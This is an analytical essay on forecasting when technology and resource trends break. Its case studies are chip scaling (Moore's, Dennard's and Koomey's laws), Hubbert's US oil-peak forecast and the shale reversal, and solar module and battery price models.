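- In August 2001 an Intel executive said that the design of its Pentium 4 processor would reach 10 gigahertz in its lifetime (Grevstad (2001), in *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*).
- In late 2002 Gelsinger himself forecast 15 gigahertz by 2010, as IT World Canada reported.

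In October 2004 Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 and turned to chips with two cores. CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium* listed heat, power consumption and the cost of testing as likely reasons. The Pentium 4 never got past 3.8 gigahertz, and the fastest desktop chips today reach only about 6, in short bursts.

Gelsinger's forecasts of transistor counts were good. He predicted more than 200 million transistors by 2005 and well over a billion by 2010, according to IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*. Intel's first dual-core desktop chip had 230 million in 2005, and a six-core chip had 1.17 billion in 2010. His forecast for another trend was off by a factor of about four, although he had named the obstacle himself.

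His optimism about heat had a precedent. In the 1980s chips were also getting too hot, and manufacturers solved the problem by switching to a circuit type called CMOS, which used about a tenth of the power. In the 2000s the industry had no similar replacement ready.

At the same conference in February 2003, Moore showed leakage rising on a steep exponential and suspected that voltage would stop falling at around one volt, which was close to right. But he added that "I sure have been wrong" about many other limits. He had earlier thought that chip features could not get smaller than one micron (a thousandth of a millimeter), and then a quarter of a micron. He also said that processor performance showed no sign of slowing. His false alarms about feature size made him discount his correct warning about voltage.

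Observers still disagree about when Dennard scaling ended. Koomey puts it around 2000, and *Thermodynamic Computing* puts it in 2005. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) concluded that it had generally held until the newest chips of 2019, because power per unit of area had stayed roughly constant in most generations. But designers limit power to keep the chip cool enough, which holds power per unit of area steady whether or not the voltage falls. Voltage is therefore the better series to watch for the end of Dennard scaling.

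### The many ends of Moore's law

Manufacturers print the patterns on chips with light, and since the 1970s experts have calculated how fine a line light can print. The standard formula is:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ lens aperture

The aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the rest of the printing process. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) reconstructs the first confident prediction, from 1977. Experts assumed a shortest practical wavelength of 0.24 microns, a largest aperture of 0.167 and a k₁ of 1, which gave a limit of 1.44 microns.

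The figure of 0.167 depended on how much depth of focus manufacturers wanted, though it looked like a law of physics. A larger lens prints finer lines but stays in focus over a shorter distance, equal to 0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture². Manufacturers wanted that distance to be three times the size of the smallest feature. The ratio of the two is 0.5 ÷ aperture, so a ratio of 3 gives an aperture of 0.167. As manufacturers learned to control focus better, they accepted a ratio of 1, which allows an aperture of 0.5 and features of 0.48 microns. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon learned to build such lenses, and better light-sensitive chemicals helped to lower k₁. Meanwhile, IBM spent over a billion dollars on X-ray printing, which was supposed to replace printing with light.

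By 1994 the supposed limit was 0.2 microns. Chip makers passed it too, and Moore reported in 2003 that they were printing lines a quarter as wide as the wavelength of the light they used.

Other predictions gave different reasons. In 1995 Moore called the territory below 0.18 microns "terra incognita" and worried most about money, since a machine that cost $12,000 in 1968 would soon have a $12 million counterpart. Two years later the Los Angeles Times' *Quantum Leaps* described costs and physics converging on a limit at 0.07 microns. The company blog Spiria reports that Moore in 1997 expected an atomic limit around 2017, and a 2007 Slashdot item reports that he gave the law another 10 to 15 years. In the mid-2010s, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law is Dead* argued that the cost of printing each layer in several exposures had already ended Moore's Law.

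| Date | Predicted limit | Reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975, Moore | Doubling slows to every two years | No wasted space left on chips | Correct, but five years earlier than he said |
| 1977, printing experts | 1.4 microns | Wavelength of light | Passed in the 1980s |
| 1994, printing experts | 0.2 microns, with light replaced in 3–4 years | Wavelength of light | 0.09 microns by 2003, still with light |
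| 1995, Moore | Nothing foreseeable below 0.18 microns | Cost and optics | 0.13 microns by 2001 |
| 1997, *Los Angeles Times* | 0.07 microns | Cost and physics | Passed in about 2006 |
| 1997 and 2007, Moore | About 2017, then 2017–2022 | Size of atoms | Transistor counts still rising in 2026 |
| 2003, Moore | 8–12 more years for conventional transistors | Shape of the transistor | Intel changed the shape in 2012 |
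| Mid-2010s, *Semiconductor Digest* | Already over | Cost of repeated exposures | New printing machines entered production in 2019 |

Moore made both successful predictions, in 1975 and 2003, and each concerned one part of the process rather than the whole. In 2003 he thought ordinary flat transistors would work down to about 30 nanometers, and he described a replacement with the gate wrapped around three sides. Intel began selling chips with that design nine years later.

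The chip industry analyst Dan Hutcheson, who has defended Moore's law since 1996, puts his record at 38 to 0 in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*. He doesn't list the 38 cases, but the table suggests he is right about the general pattern. However, someone who used that record as a base rate in 2001 would have wrongly dismissed Gelsinger's warning about heat, because the record covers transistor counts and the warning was about power.

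### Koomey's law after 2000

The end of falling voltages also slowed the growth in energy efficiency, but no one reported this clearly for about fifteen years. In 2011 Koomey and his colleagues published a history of computing efficiency since 1946, showing that it had doubled about every 1.6 years. They expected the trends to continue, writing in the abstract that "we have every reason to believe that they will" (Koomey 2011, *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*).

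Koomey later looked at the years after 2000 separately and found that the doubling time for energy efficiency had already lengthened to 2.6 years, as he explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*. At that pace efficiency improves 14-fold in a decade, compared with 76-fold at the earlier pace. But the whole record covers a ten-billion-fold gain, so on a logarithmic chart this fivefold shortfall takes up only about 7 percent of the height. A single line through all the data hid the break, though a search for break dates might well have found it.

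The chip maker AMD later gave Koomey better data for 2008 to 2016, which fell almost exactly on the slower line. Supercomputer efficiency has grown slightly faster, doubling every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019 by one estimate (Koomey, in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*) and every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023 by another (*Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*).

Koomey and his co-author at AMD also argued that peak efficiency matters less than efficiency in typical use, which was still improving quickly because idle computers used less and less power. This is reasonable for laptops, which sit idle most of the time. But it replaces a series that had slowed with one that had not, and a forecast should not get credit for a series it did not cover.

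### How the total can keep growing

A chip's performance is roughly the number of cores times the clock speed times the work each core does per cycle, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of the growth rates of those three factors. If clock speed grows 25 percent a year and work per cycle grows 20 percent, performance grows 50 percent a year, about the rate Moore reported for Intel's processors from 1971 to 2003. If clock speed then stops growing, performance growth drops to 20 percent, but 25 percent annual growth in the number of cores would make up the whole loss. People who describe AI progress as a stack of S-curves make a similar argument.

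Adding cores works because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. Two units at half speed do the same work as one at full speed and use less energy. But programmers have to split the work into parts that can run at the same time, and many programs don't split well. Neural networks do, because they consist mostly of multiplications that don't depend on one another. The trend therefore continued best in graphics processors and AI chips.

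Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the gains in AI chips to higher transistor counts, specialized designs and simpler number formats. Some of the transistor growth is a substitution of two pieces of silicon for one larger piece. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 has 80 billion transistors, and its successor, Blackwell, has 208 billion. But Blackwell is two pieces of silicon in one package, each with only 30 percent more transistors than the H100. Moore's "larger chips" were no longer possible because printing machines can't expose a larger area at once.

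| Curve | Earlier pace | When it broke | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubled yearly, then every two years | 1975, with a further slowdown since the 2010s | Still rising, partly by joining pieces of silicon |
| Clock speed | About doubled each generation | About 2004 | About 6 gigahertz at most |
| Power per unit of area | Constant in theory, rising in practice | Voltage stopped falling in 2000–2005 | Set by what the cooling can handle |
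| Computations per unit of energy | Doubled every 1.6 years | About 2000 | Doubling about every 2 years in leading AI chips |
| Cost per transistor | Halved every 19 months | Disputed, perhaps the early 2010s | Falling slowly, if at all |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power buyers of AI chips get per dollar rose 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 36 to 66 percent. This measure differs from cost per transistor because it also reflects better designs and Nvidia's profits. Growth was about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. An analyst who called a plateau in mid-2024 would have had six quarters of supporting data but would have been wrong within a year.

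Total computing power has grown much faster than the performance of any single chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Their energy efficiency improves about 40 percent a year (Epoch AI's *AI energy use*), so the electricity needed to run each year's new chips must grow about 1.8-fold annually. Buyers are making up for slower chip improvement by spending more money and using more electricity, so limits on the electricity grid or on investment could now break the growth in total computing power.

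### When a physical limit makes a good call

The 1977 calculation about light and the 1974 remark about leakage both came from textbook physics, but only leakage proved to be a lasting obstacle. In the printing formula, the experts had treated the current values for the lens, the chemicals and the wavelength as permanent, but engineers could improve all three. Leakage depends on temperature, and nobody could cool ordinary computers enough to matter. So a good test of such an argument is to ask how hard it would be to change each term in the formula.

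A trend can slow even when its physical limit is far away. In 2011 Koomey and his colleagues took comfort from the physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 estimate that efficiency could improve by a factor of 100 billion. It had improved less than 100,000-fold by then, and at the old pace the remaining million-fold gain would have taken about 30 years. But a nearer limit, on voltage, had already slowed the trend.

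The latest prediction of this type is in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes Koomey's law as already flattening and puts the energy floor for conventional chips at around 100 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per operation. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the H100, released in 2022, uses about 700 femtojoules per operation on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent a year, chips would close that sevenfold gap about six years after the H100's release, so efficiency growth would have to break by about 2028.

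But "operations" vary in size. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), the energy needed to switch a single logic gate ranges from 0.1 to 100 femtojoules, and a calculation on shorter numbers needs fewer gates. Fetching one 16-bit number from memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules, over 500 times as much as the arithmetic, so designers can also save energy by moving less data. The 100-femtojoule floor therefore looks more like the 1.4-micron limit than the voltage limit. It may well stop efficiency gains in 16-bit arithmetic around 2030 without stopping AI from becoming more efficient.

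## US oil production: a peak called in advance and later undone

The limit on oil production looks simpler than any limit on computer chips, because the ground holds a fixed amount of oil. In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that American output, which had grown for almost a century, would peak between about 1965 and 1970. Output peaked in 1970 and then fell until 2008, when new drilling methods reversed the decline. It is now more than 40 percent above the 1970 peak.

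### The 1956 forecast

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, started from two facts. Output of a finite resource begins at zero and must end at zero, and on a chart of yearly output the area under the curve equals the total amount ever produced. Knowing that total therefore limits how the curve can continue from output so far.

Hubbert relied on other geologists for his total. Lewis Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey had estimated that the land area of the United States would yield 110 billion barrels. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, then added 20 billion for offshore fields, bringing the total to 150 billion. As a check, he took Wallace Pratt's separate estimate of 170 billion barrels for all petroleum liquids, removed the share that was not crude oil, and got 144 billion.

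By the end of 1955, American wells had produced 52.5 billion barrels of oil and were adding 2.4 billion a year. If they would ultimately produce 150 billion, output had to peak in about 1965 to leave enough oil for the long decline. Hubbert then assumed an extra 50 billion barrels, equal to eight of the giant East Texas fields, which delayed the peak only to about 1970.

Deming's critical history, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (2023), puts the actual 1970 peak at 3.5 billion barrels. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* gives Hubbert's forecast as around 3 billion, which was about 14 percent too low. His higher case predicted the correct year, but the estimate he thought most likely put the peak five years too early.

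### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

The running total of oil produced follows an S-curve, and yearly output is the slope of that curve, so the peak in output is the S-curve's inflection point. Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand and adopted the logistic formula later. On a logistic curve:

growth rate = r(1 − P/K)

P is the current level, in this case the barrels produced to date. K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when P is tiny compared with K. The growth rate is 1 percent below r when P reaches 1 percent of the ceiling, 10 percent below at 10 percent, and 30 percent below at 30 percent. At half the ceiling, the growth rate is half of r and the curve reaches its inflection point.

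An analyst who has measured a growth rate g can turn the formula around to estimate the ceiling:

K = P ÷ (1 − g/r)

Early on, g is almost equal to r, so the estimate depends on a small difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose a series has an initial growth rate of 5 percent, a true ceiling of 1,000, and yearly noise of 1.5 points. Even a 25-year average of its growth rate is typically off by 0.3 points. The table shows how an error that size affects the estimate.

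| Level reached | True growth rate | Estimated ceiling if measured growth is 0.3 points too low | Estimated ceiling if it is 0.3 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1% of ceiling) | 4.95% | 143 | No ceiling at all |
| 100 (10%) | 4.5% | 625 | 2,500 |
| 300 (30%) | 3.5% | 833 | 1,250 |
| 500 (50%) | 2.5% | 893 | 1,136 |

These estimates assume that the analyst knows the initial rate exactly, but nobody does. Hubbert had measured growth of 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930. In 1955 American wells added 4.6 percent to the total produced until then. Given that figure, an initial rate of 7.5 percent would imply a ceiling of 136 billion barrels, and 6 percent would imply 227 billion. The slowdown after 1930 might also have come from the Depression and state limits on output, in which case it implied no ceiling.

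Even with three more decades of data, the ceiling on total US oil production remained uncertain. Cutler Cleveland and Robert Kaufmann fitted logistic curves to output through 1988 and found that ceilings from 160 to 250 billion barrels fit almost equally well, with the curves explaining 98.8 to 99.1 percent of the variation.

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured this uncertainty in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. When the data covered at least half the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10 percent, the error in the ceiling was below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis puts the confidence at 95 percent for roughly the same conditions. But data that cover half the curve already reach the inflection point, where output peaks, so this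 rule can't help predict a peak in oil output.

Modis also warned that every fitting program tends to put the ceiling too low, and that noise makes the bias worse. He tries to correct for it by running several fits and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. Forecasts of solar deployment were also too low for years.

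Sandberg and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that the S-curve that best fits early data often puts the ceiling at about twice the current level and the inflection point close to the present. An analyst who fits an S-curve to a growing series is therefore likely to conclude in almost any year that the turn is near.

They also ran a simulation in which the true ceiling was 1. They estimated the ceiling from five noisy measurements, the last taken when the curve had reached 27 percent of its ceiling. Over 500 runs the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. Averages close to 1 are weak evidence of accuracy here, because the researchers considered only ceilings between 0 and 2 and treated them all as equally likely at the start. With no data, the average estimate would have been 1.

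Real curves may also not follow the logistic formula. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and then slow. Before that point, curves with very different ceilings are identical, so no one could tell them apart even with perfect data. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organization that tests AI models, gave a similar reason for not estimating when time horizons would plateau.

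### A ceiling from outside the curve

Hubbert avoided this problem by taking the ceiling from geologists' estimates instead of from the bend in the production curve. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) lists this outside estimate as a key feature of his method. His forecast therefore depended on which estimate he chose, and the estimates differed widely.

If production follows a symmetrical curve, it peaks when half the oil is gone. The table shows when the United States would have produced half its oil under four estimates of the total from the period, if output had kept growing 2.5 percent a year, about its actual pace from 1955 to 1970. Growth would slow before a peak, so the later dates are somewhat too early.

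| Estimated total, billions of barrels | Source | Halfway point | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Hubbert's main case | 75 | 1964 |
| 200 | Hubbert's higher case | 100 | 1972 |
| 300 | Interior Department, 1956 | 150 | 1984 |
| 590 | A Geological Survey estimate, cited in 1962 | 295 | 2006 |

Vincent McKelvey of the Geological Survey thought even 590 billion barrels was a conservative estimate, according to Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*. A forecaster who trusted the government's geologists would have expected production to grow for decades more.

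Discoveries gave Hubbert another outside signal, since companies must find oil before they can produce it. According to a book review from the IAEE, an association of energy economists, he argued in 1963 that discoveries in the lower 48 states (all but Alaska and Hawaii) had already peaked and that production had to follow. Oil & Gas Journal's *World oil supply* puts the delay between the two peaks at about 35 years in the lower 48 and 15 years in the former Soviet Union. A peak in discoveries shows that a production peak is coming but is less useful for dating it, because the delay varies so much and analysts can measure it only after production has peaked.

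Hubbert was uncomfortable relying on other people's guesses about undiscovered oil. He later found a way to estimate the total from production data, as Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* (2011) explains. In 1962 he fitted a logistic curve to output from 1911 to 1961 and used the curve's ceiling as his estimate of the total. The new method looked more rigorous, but it left out the outside information that had made his first forecast possible.

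### How much of the success was luck

Kaufmann and Cleveland (2001), in *Oil Production in the Lower 48 States*, called the accuracy of Hubbert's curve "fortuitous." They explained most of the changes in output from 1938 to 1991 with oil prices, production costs and the decisions of the Texas Railroad Commission, which limited how much oil Texas wells could produce. Hubbert's method did not include prices or regulators. Between 1957 and 1968, the commission's limits kept more than half of the state's capacity idle. Without them, the national peak might well have come earlier, but they also kept prices high, which encouraged drilling elsewhere, so their overall effect on the date is unclear.

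Hubbert's more accurate peak date came from his weaker estimate. He had built up the 150-billion-barrel estimate piece by piece, but AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* describes the extra 50 billion in the higher one as an arbitrary addition.

Even with hindsight, a logistic curve misdates the peak in US oil production. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, fitted one to a century of output from ordinary American wells and put the peak in June 1976, give or take three months. The actual peak was in 1970. Mazza (2021), in *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation*, also got 1976. Alaskan oil, which began to flow in quantity in the late 1970s, probably explains some of the six-year gap. But the three-month margin of error shows that a fit can seem precise and still get the date of the peak wrong.

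Resilience's *M. King Hubbert’s Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* fitted a curve to output in the lower 48 states from 1942 to 1970 and got a total of 196 billion barrels, close to Hubbert's higher case. His defenders say his method worked on data from before the peak, but this fit is weak support for his 1956 forecast because data through 1970 include the peak itself.

A better defense of Hubbert's forecast is that predicting the date of the peak did not require an accurate estimate of total recoverable oil. Raising the estimate by a third delayed the peak by only about five years, since rising output uses up extra oil quickly. The forecast also held up when oil prices quadrupled after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Higher prices should have revived production if low prices had caused the decline, but output stayed below its 1970 level for more than four decades. Hubbert therefore deserves credit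 for predicting a peak within about fifteen years when official estimates implied a much longer wait, though matching the exact year was probably luck.

### How shale reversed the decline

American output fell to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, about half its 1970 level. It then rose past the old peak to 4.0 billion in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion in 2019. Deming calculates that 2019 output was more than 13 times what Hubbert's main curve implied and more than 6 times what his higher curve implied.

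The new oil came from shale and similar dense rock. In an ordinary oil field, oil seeps through porous rock into a well, but in shale the pores barely connect, so little oil flows. Drillers learned to turn a well sideways along the shale layer and crack the rock with high-pressure fluid (hydraulic fracturing, or fracking).

Hubbert noted that companies recovered only about a third of the oil underground and that better technology would probably raise this share. But he thought the improvement would be too slow to change the date of the peak within 10 or 15 years, and would mainly make the later decline gentler. He was right about the first 15 years. His estimate of 150 billion barrels counted only oil that the methods of his day could extract, so better methods could push output past it. Cumulative output reached 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021.

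This makes the Interior Department's estimate of 300 billion barrels look closer to the final total than either of Hubbert's figures, although it would have put the peak in the 1980s. Dating a peak requires estimating how much oil companies can extract with the technology they will have before the peak. Nobody in 1956 could have predicted from a production chart when fracking would arrive.

Hubbert's own paper showed that oil production can recover after a peak. Production in Illinois peaked around 1910 and declined for about 25 years. Then companies began searching with the seismograph, which uses sound waves to map buried rock, and output rose to a second peak in 1940 about four times as high as the first. Hubbert expected a third wave of production because drillers had not yet explored the state's deeper rocks.

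His other example was Ohio, where production had peaked in about 1896 and declined steadily since, and he drew the national curve with a similar shape. He later argued that in a large region the irregularities of small areas cancel out, leaving a single main peak. That is reasonable when new methods reach different places at different times, but fracking raised output in several large fields within a few years of each other. Ohio itself produced more oil in 2019 than at its peak in the 1890s.

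Output has kept rising since. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, reports a record 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025 in *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). That is about 5 billion barrels a year, 43 percent above 1970. According to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026), companies raised output in 2025 with 5 percent fewer drilling rigs and 1 percent fewer wells, so technology was still increasing output per well.

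Analysts have nevertheless kept fitting S-curves to shale. Modis used data up to spring 2018, when he estimated that fracking had completed 30 percent of its curve. He gave the curve's ceiling an error of plus or minus 30 percent and expected fracking output to peak in February 2021, give or take a year and a half. He forecast total American oil production of 2.9 billion barrels in 2025, 42 percent below the actual figure. Mazza estimated that the shale wave had peaked in mid-2020, but noted that only future data could confirm it.

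Modis had taken his margins of error from simulations he ran with Debecker, which measure how far noise can throw off a fit when the underlying process really is logistic. They cannot account for better drilling or higher prices. Modis calls shale oil a "mutation" that opened a new S-curve, and he defends the logistic curve as a natural law that holds unless something unprecedented happens. That may describe the past well, but a forecaster cannot know when the next mutation will come.

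Prices also affect how much shale oil is worth extracting. In a March 2026 survey, executives said they needed an average of $63 to $69 a barrel to cover costs in the main parts of the Permian Basin, a region of Texas and New Mexico that produces about half of American oil. The American benchmark price averaged $65 in 2025 and $84 in the first eight months of 2026, as supply disruptions in the Middle East pushed prices up. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts American output of 13.9 million barrels a day in 2026 and 14.3 million in 2027.

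### Calls of a world peak

The 1970 peak made Hubbert famous, and his idea became the basis of government policy. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told the country that world oil production could probably rise for only another six or eight years. McKelvey, who by then directed the Geological Survey and had long disagreed with Hubbert, resigned under pressure. Predictions of an imminent world peak continued for decades.

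| Call | Series | Predicted peak | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1910, US Geological Survey | US output | Oil running out, no date | Grew until 1970 |
| 1956, Hubbert | US output | 1965 to about 1970 | Peaked in 1970, passed that peak in 2018 |
| 1956, Hubbert | World output | About 2000 | Kept growing |
| 1977, Carter | World output | 1983–1985 | 21.7 billion barrels in 1977, 34 billion in 2018 |
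| 1998, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère | World output | Shortly after 2000 | Kept growing |
| By 2016, Laherrère | World output of all oil liquids | About 2020, at 94 million barrels a day | Passed 100 million before 2020 |
| 2018 data, Modis | US fracking | Early 2021 | Record US output in 2025 |
| 2021, Mazza | US fracking | Mid-2020 | Record US output in 2025 |

The later Laherrère forecast appears in *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption* (2016). In the table, the only correct forecast is Hubbert's for the United States. The table lists only a selection of forecasts, but *Sigmoids behaving badly* collects more published dates for a world peak, and almost all of the dates that have passed were wrong.

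Most of these world forecasts relied on more than a curve. Hubbert based his world ceiling of 1,250 billion barrels on the same kind of geological estimates as his American one. Campbell and Laherrère used a large private database of oil fields, which made their work nearly impossible to check, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment*. A ceiling estimated independently of the curve therefore does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

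One difference is how thoroughly people had explored each area. By 1956 Americans had been drilling for nearly a century, and Hubbert's adjustments raised Weeks's figure for American land by less than a fifth. Weeks had estimated 155 billion barrels for the Middle East, but within about eight years new discoveries led Hubbert to use 375 billion, which he called only a rough order of magnitude.

Oil estimates can keep growing even in well-explored areas, because companies usually learn that a field holds more than they first reported. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert’s Unreliability* tested Hubbert's method on two old oil regions, California's San Joaquin Valley and the Permian Basin, and found that it underestimated both. The Permian now produces about 6.8 million barrels a day, more than the whole country did in 2008.

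## Solar power: a levelling-off forecast year after year

Analysts who fitted S-curves to shale oil put its peak too early. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments on energy, made a similar mistake about solar power without fitting a curve. For almost two decades, it published projections in which the world added roughly the same amount of solar capacity every year. But yearly additions grew more than tenfold between 2015 and 2025. They fell in 2026, just after most forecasters had begun to expect growth.

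Solar power has two trends that can break separately. One is the price of a module (a finished panel) in dollars per watt. The other is deployment, the capacity installers add each year, in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts).

### Price as a random walk

Solar capacity cost $256 a watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built a simple model to test how long such a trend can be expected to last:

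yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in that logarithm and is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls about 9.5 percent a year. The last term, nₜ, is the year's random shock, whose typical size is K.

In this model, called a random walk with drift, shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price 15 percent, the next forecast starts from the higher price. The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms and assumes the price will return to it. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

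To forecast τ years ahead, the analyst takes the latest cost and extends it at the average rate of the last m yearly changes. The expected squared error, in logarithms, is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which add up year after year. The τ²/m term comes from a slight error in the estimated drift, whose effect also grows with every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. The table gives the typical error for K = 0.15, the value for solar modules. An entry of 1.72 means the actual price could easily be 1.72 times the forecast, or the forecast divided by 1.72.

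| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes in the record | 33 yearly changes | Unlimited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 2.34 | 1.96 |

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper, including transistors, polystyrene, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly cost changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

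The errors grew with the forecast period, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. They set the carry-over at 0.63, the value that best fitted the errors, and used it for every technology.

The tests also used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes. With more data, the errors shrank about as much as they would if drifts were constant. If drifts had often changed, old data would have been misleading and longer records would not have helped much. Several of the 53 records contain clear trend breaks, but these were too small or too rare to make the method useless.

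The choice of technologies probably makes this result look a little better than it should. Farmer and Lafond used the full records to pick technologies that were improving, so they left out nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster partway through a record would not have known which technologies to leave out. Even among the 53 they kept, progress more than about a decade ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

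### The solar price forecast

For solar modules, the drift was −0.10 and K was 0.15, based on 33 yearly changes. The middle forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 a watt in 2013 dollars, with a two-in-three chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent.

The same formula gives a middle forecast of $0.22 a watt for 2026 and a two-in-three range of $0.09 to $0.53. According to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026), a common type of module averaged €0.114 a watt in Europe in September 2026. The median American price of $0.385 is about three times as high. In 2013 dollars, assuming roughly 40 percent inflation since then, the European price is about $0.09, at the bottom of the range, and the American price is about $0.28, a little above the middle forecast.

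The American module price rose 35 percent between July and October 2026, ahead of new import rules that set a minimum price of $0.38 a watt for foreign modules. A forecaster who modelled only one country's price could mistake this for a break in the technology trend, but European prices were falling at the time. The cost of building whole solar plants also kept falling. Kizhakedath (2026) reports in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* that 2025 was the fifteenth year of decline in figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA).

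### How far a price can stray

An analyst can also use the model to test for false alarms. The analyst sets a limit two standard errors above the trend and suspects a break only if the price goes past it. In the table, the price starts at 100 and the analyst has solar's record of 33 yearly changes.

| Years later | Price on trend | Limit if shocks are independent | Limit if shocks partly carry over |
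|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 123 | 123 |
| 3 | 74 | 127 | 147 |
| 5 | 61 | 125 | 156 |
| 10 | 37 | 109 | 158 |
| 15 | 22 | 91 | 149 |

If the price stopped falling and stayed at 100, it would cross the independent-shock limit after a little over 12 years. The detection formula from the productivity case gives 9 years, but it assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly. With a carry-over of 0.63, a flat price would take 34 years to cross the limit. Solar's record shows almost no carry-over, so 12 years is probably the better estimate, although one short series isn't enough to be sure.

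A different calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose an analyst starts by giving a 4 percent chance that the price has stopped falling. If the shocks are independent, each flat year multiplies the odds of a break by about 1.25, so a break becomes the more likely explanation after about 14 flat years.

### Two price shocks that passed

Most solar modules contain purified silicon, and around 2004 demand for it began to exceed supply. Module prices had been falling for decades, but they stayed at about $3.50 to $4 a watt until late 2008, roughly flat after inflation. They then dropped to about $2 by the end of 2009, as new silicon plants opened and the financial crisis cut demand.

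After four flat years, the price was about 50 percent above trend, or 0.40 in logarithms. With K at 0.15 and the 24 yearly changes available in 2004, the typical four-year error is 0.32. The gap was only 1.2 times that, so the test would have correctly found no break.

However, an analyst in 2008 might not have used a K of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond note that their estimate of K is high partly because the price departed so far from its trend in the early 2000s. Across their 53 technologies, K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, which gives roughly 0.10 for solar. With that value, the gap was 1.9 standard errors, and a further rise of a few percent would have set off a false alarm.

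Knowing the cause would have helped more than a better test. The cost of turning silicon into modules was still falling, but the shortage let manufacturers charge more than their costs. Once the shortage ended, the price fell much faster than the old trend. By 2013 it was roughly half of what an analyst would have forecast by extending the trend from 2004.

Battery prices also seemed to be reversing in 2022. In the annual survey by the research company BloombergNEF, the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell 89 percent between 2010 and 2021, a drift of −0.20. In 2022 it rose 7 percent after inflation, to $151 per kilowatt-hour, because lithium and other materials had become expensive. This was the first increase since the survey began. Farmer and Lafond's rule gives a K of about 0.17 for a technology improving this fast, which puts the surprise at 1.5 standard errors. The price would have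 had to rise about 17 percent to cross the limit in one year. Battery prices fell again in each of the next three years, reaching $108 in 2025.

### Experience curves

Another way to forecast prices uses production instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of building airplanes fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this an experience curve. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, write it as:

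yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ω(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + ηₜ

Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production, ω measures how strongly cost responds to x, and η is the random shock. If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, ω is −0.32.

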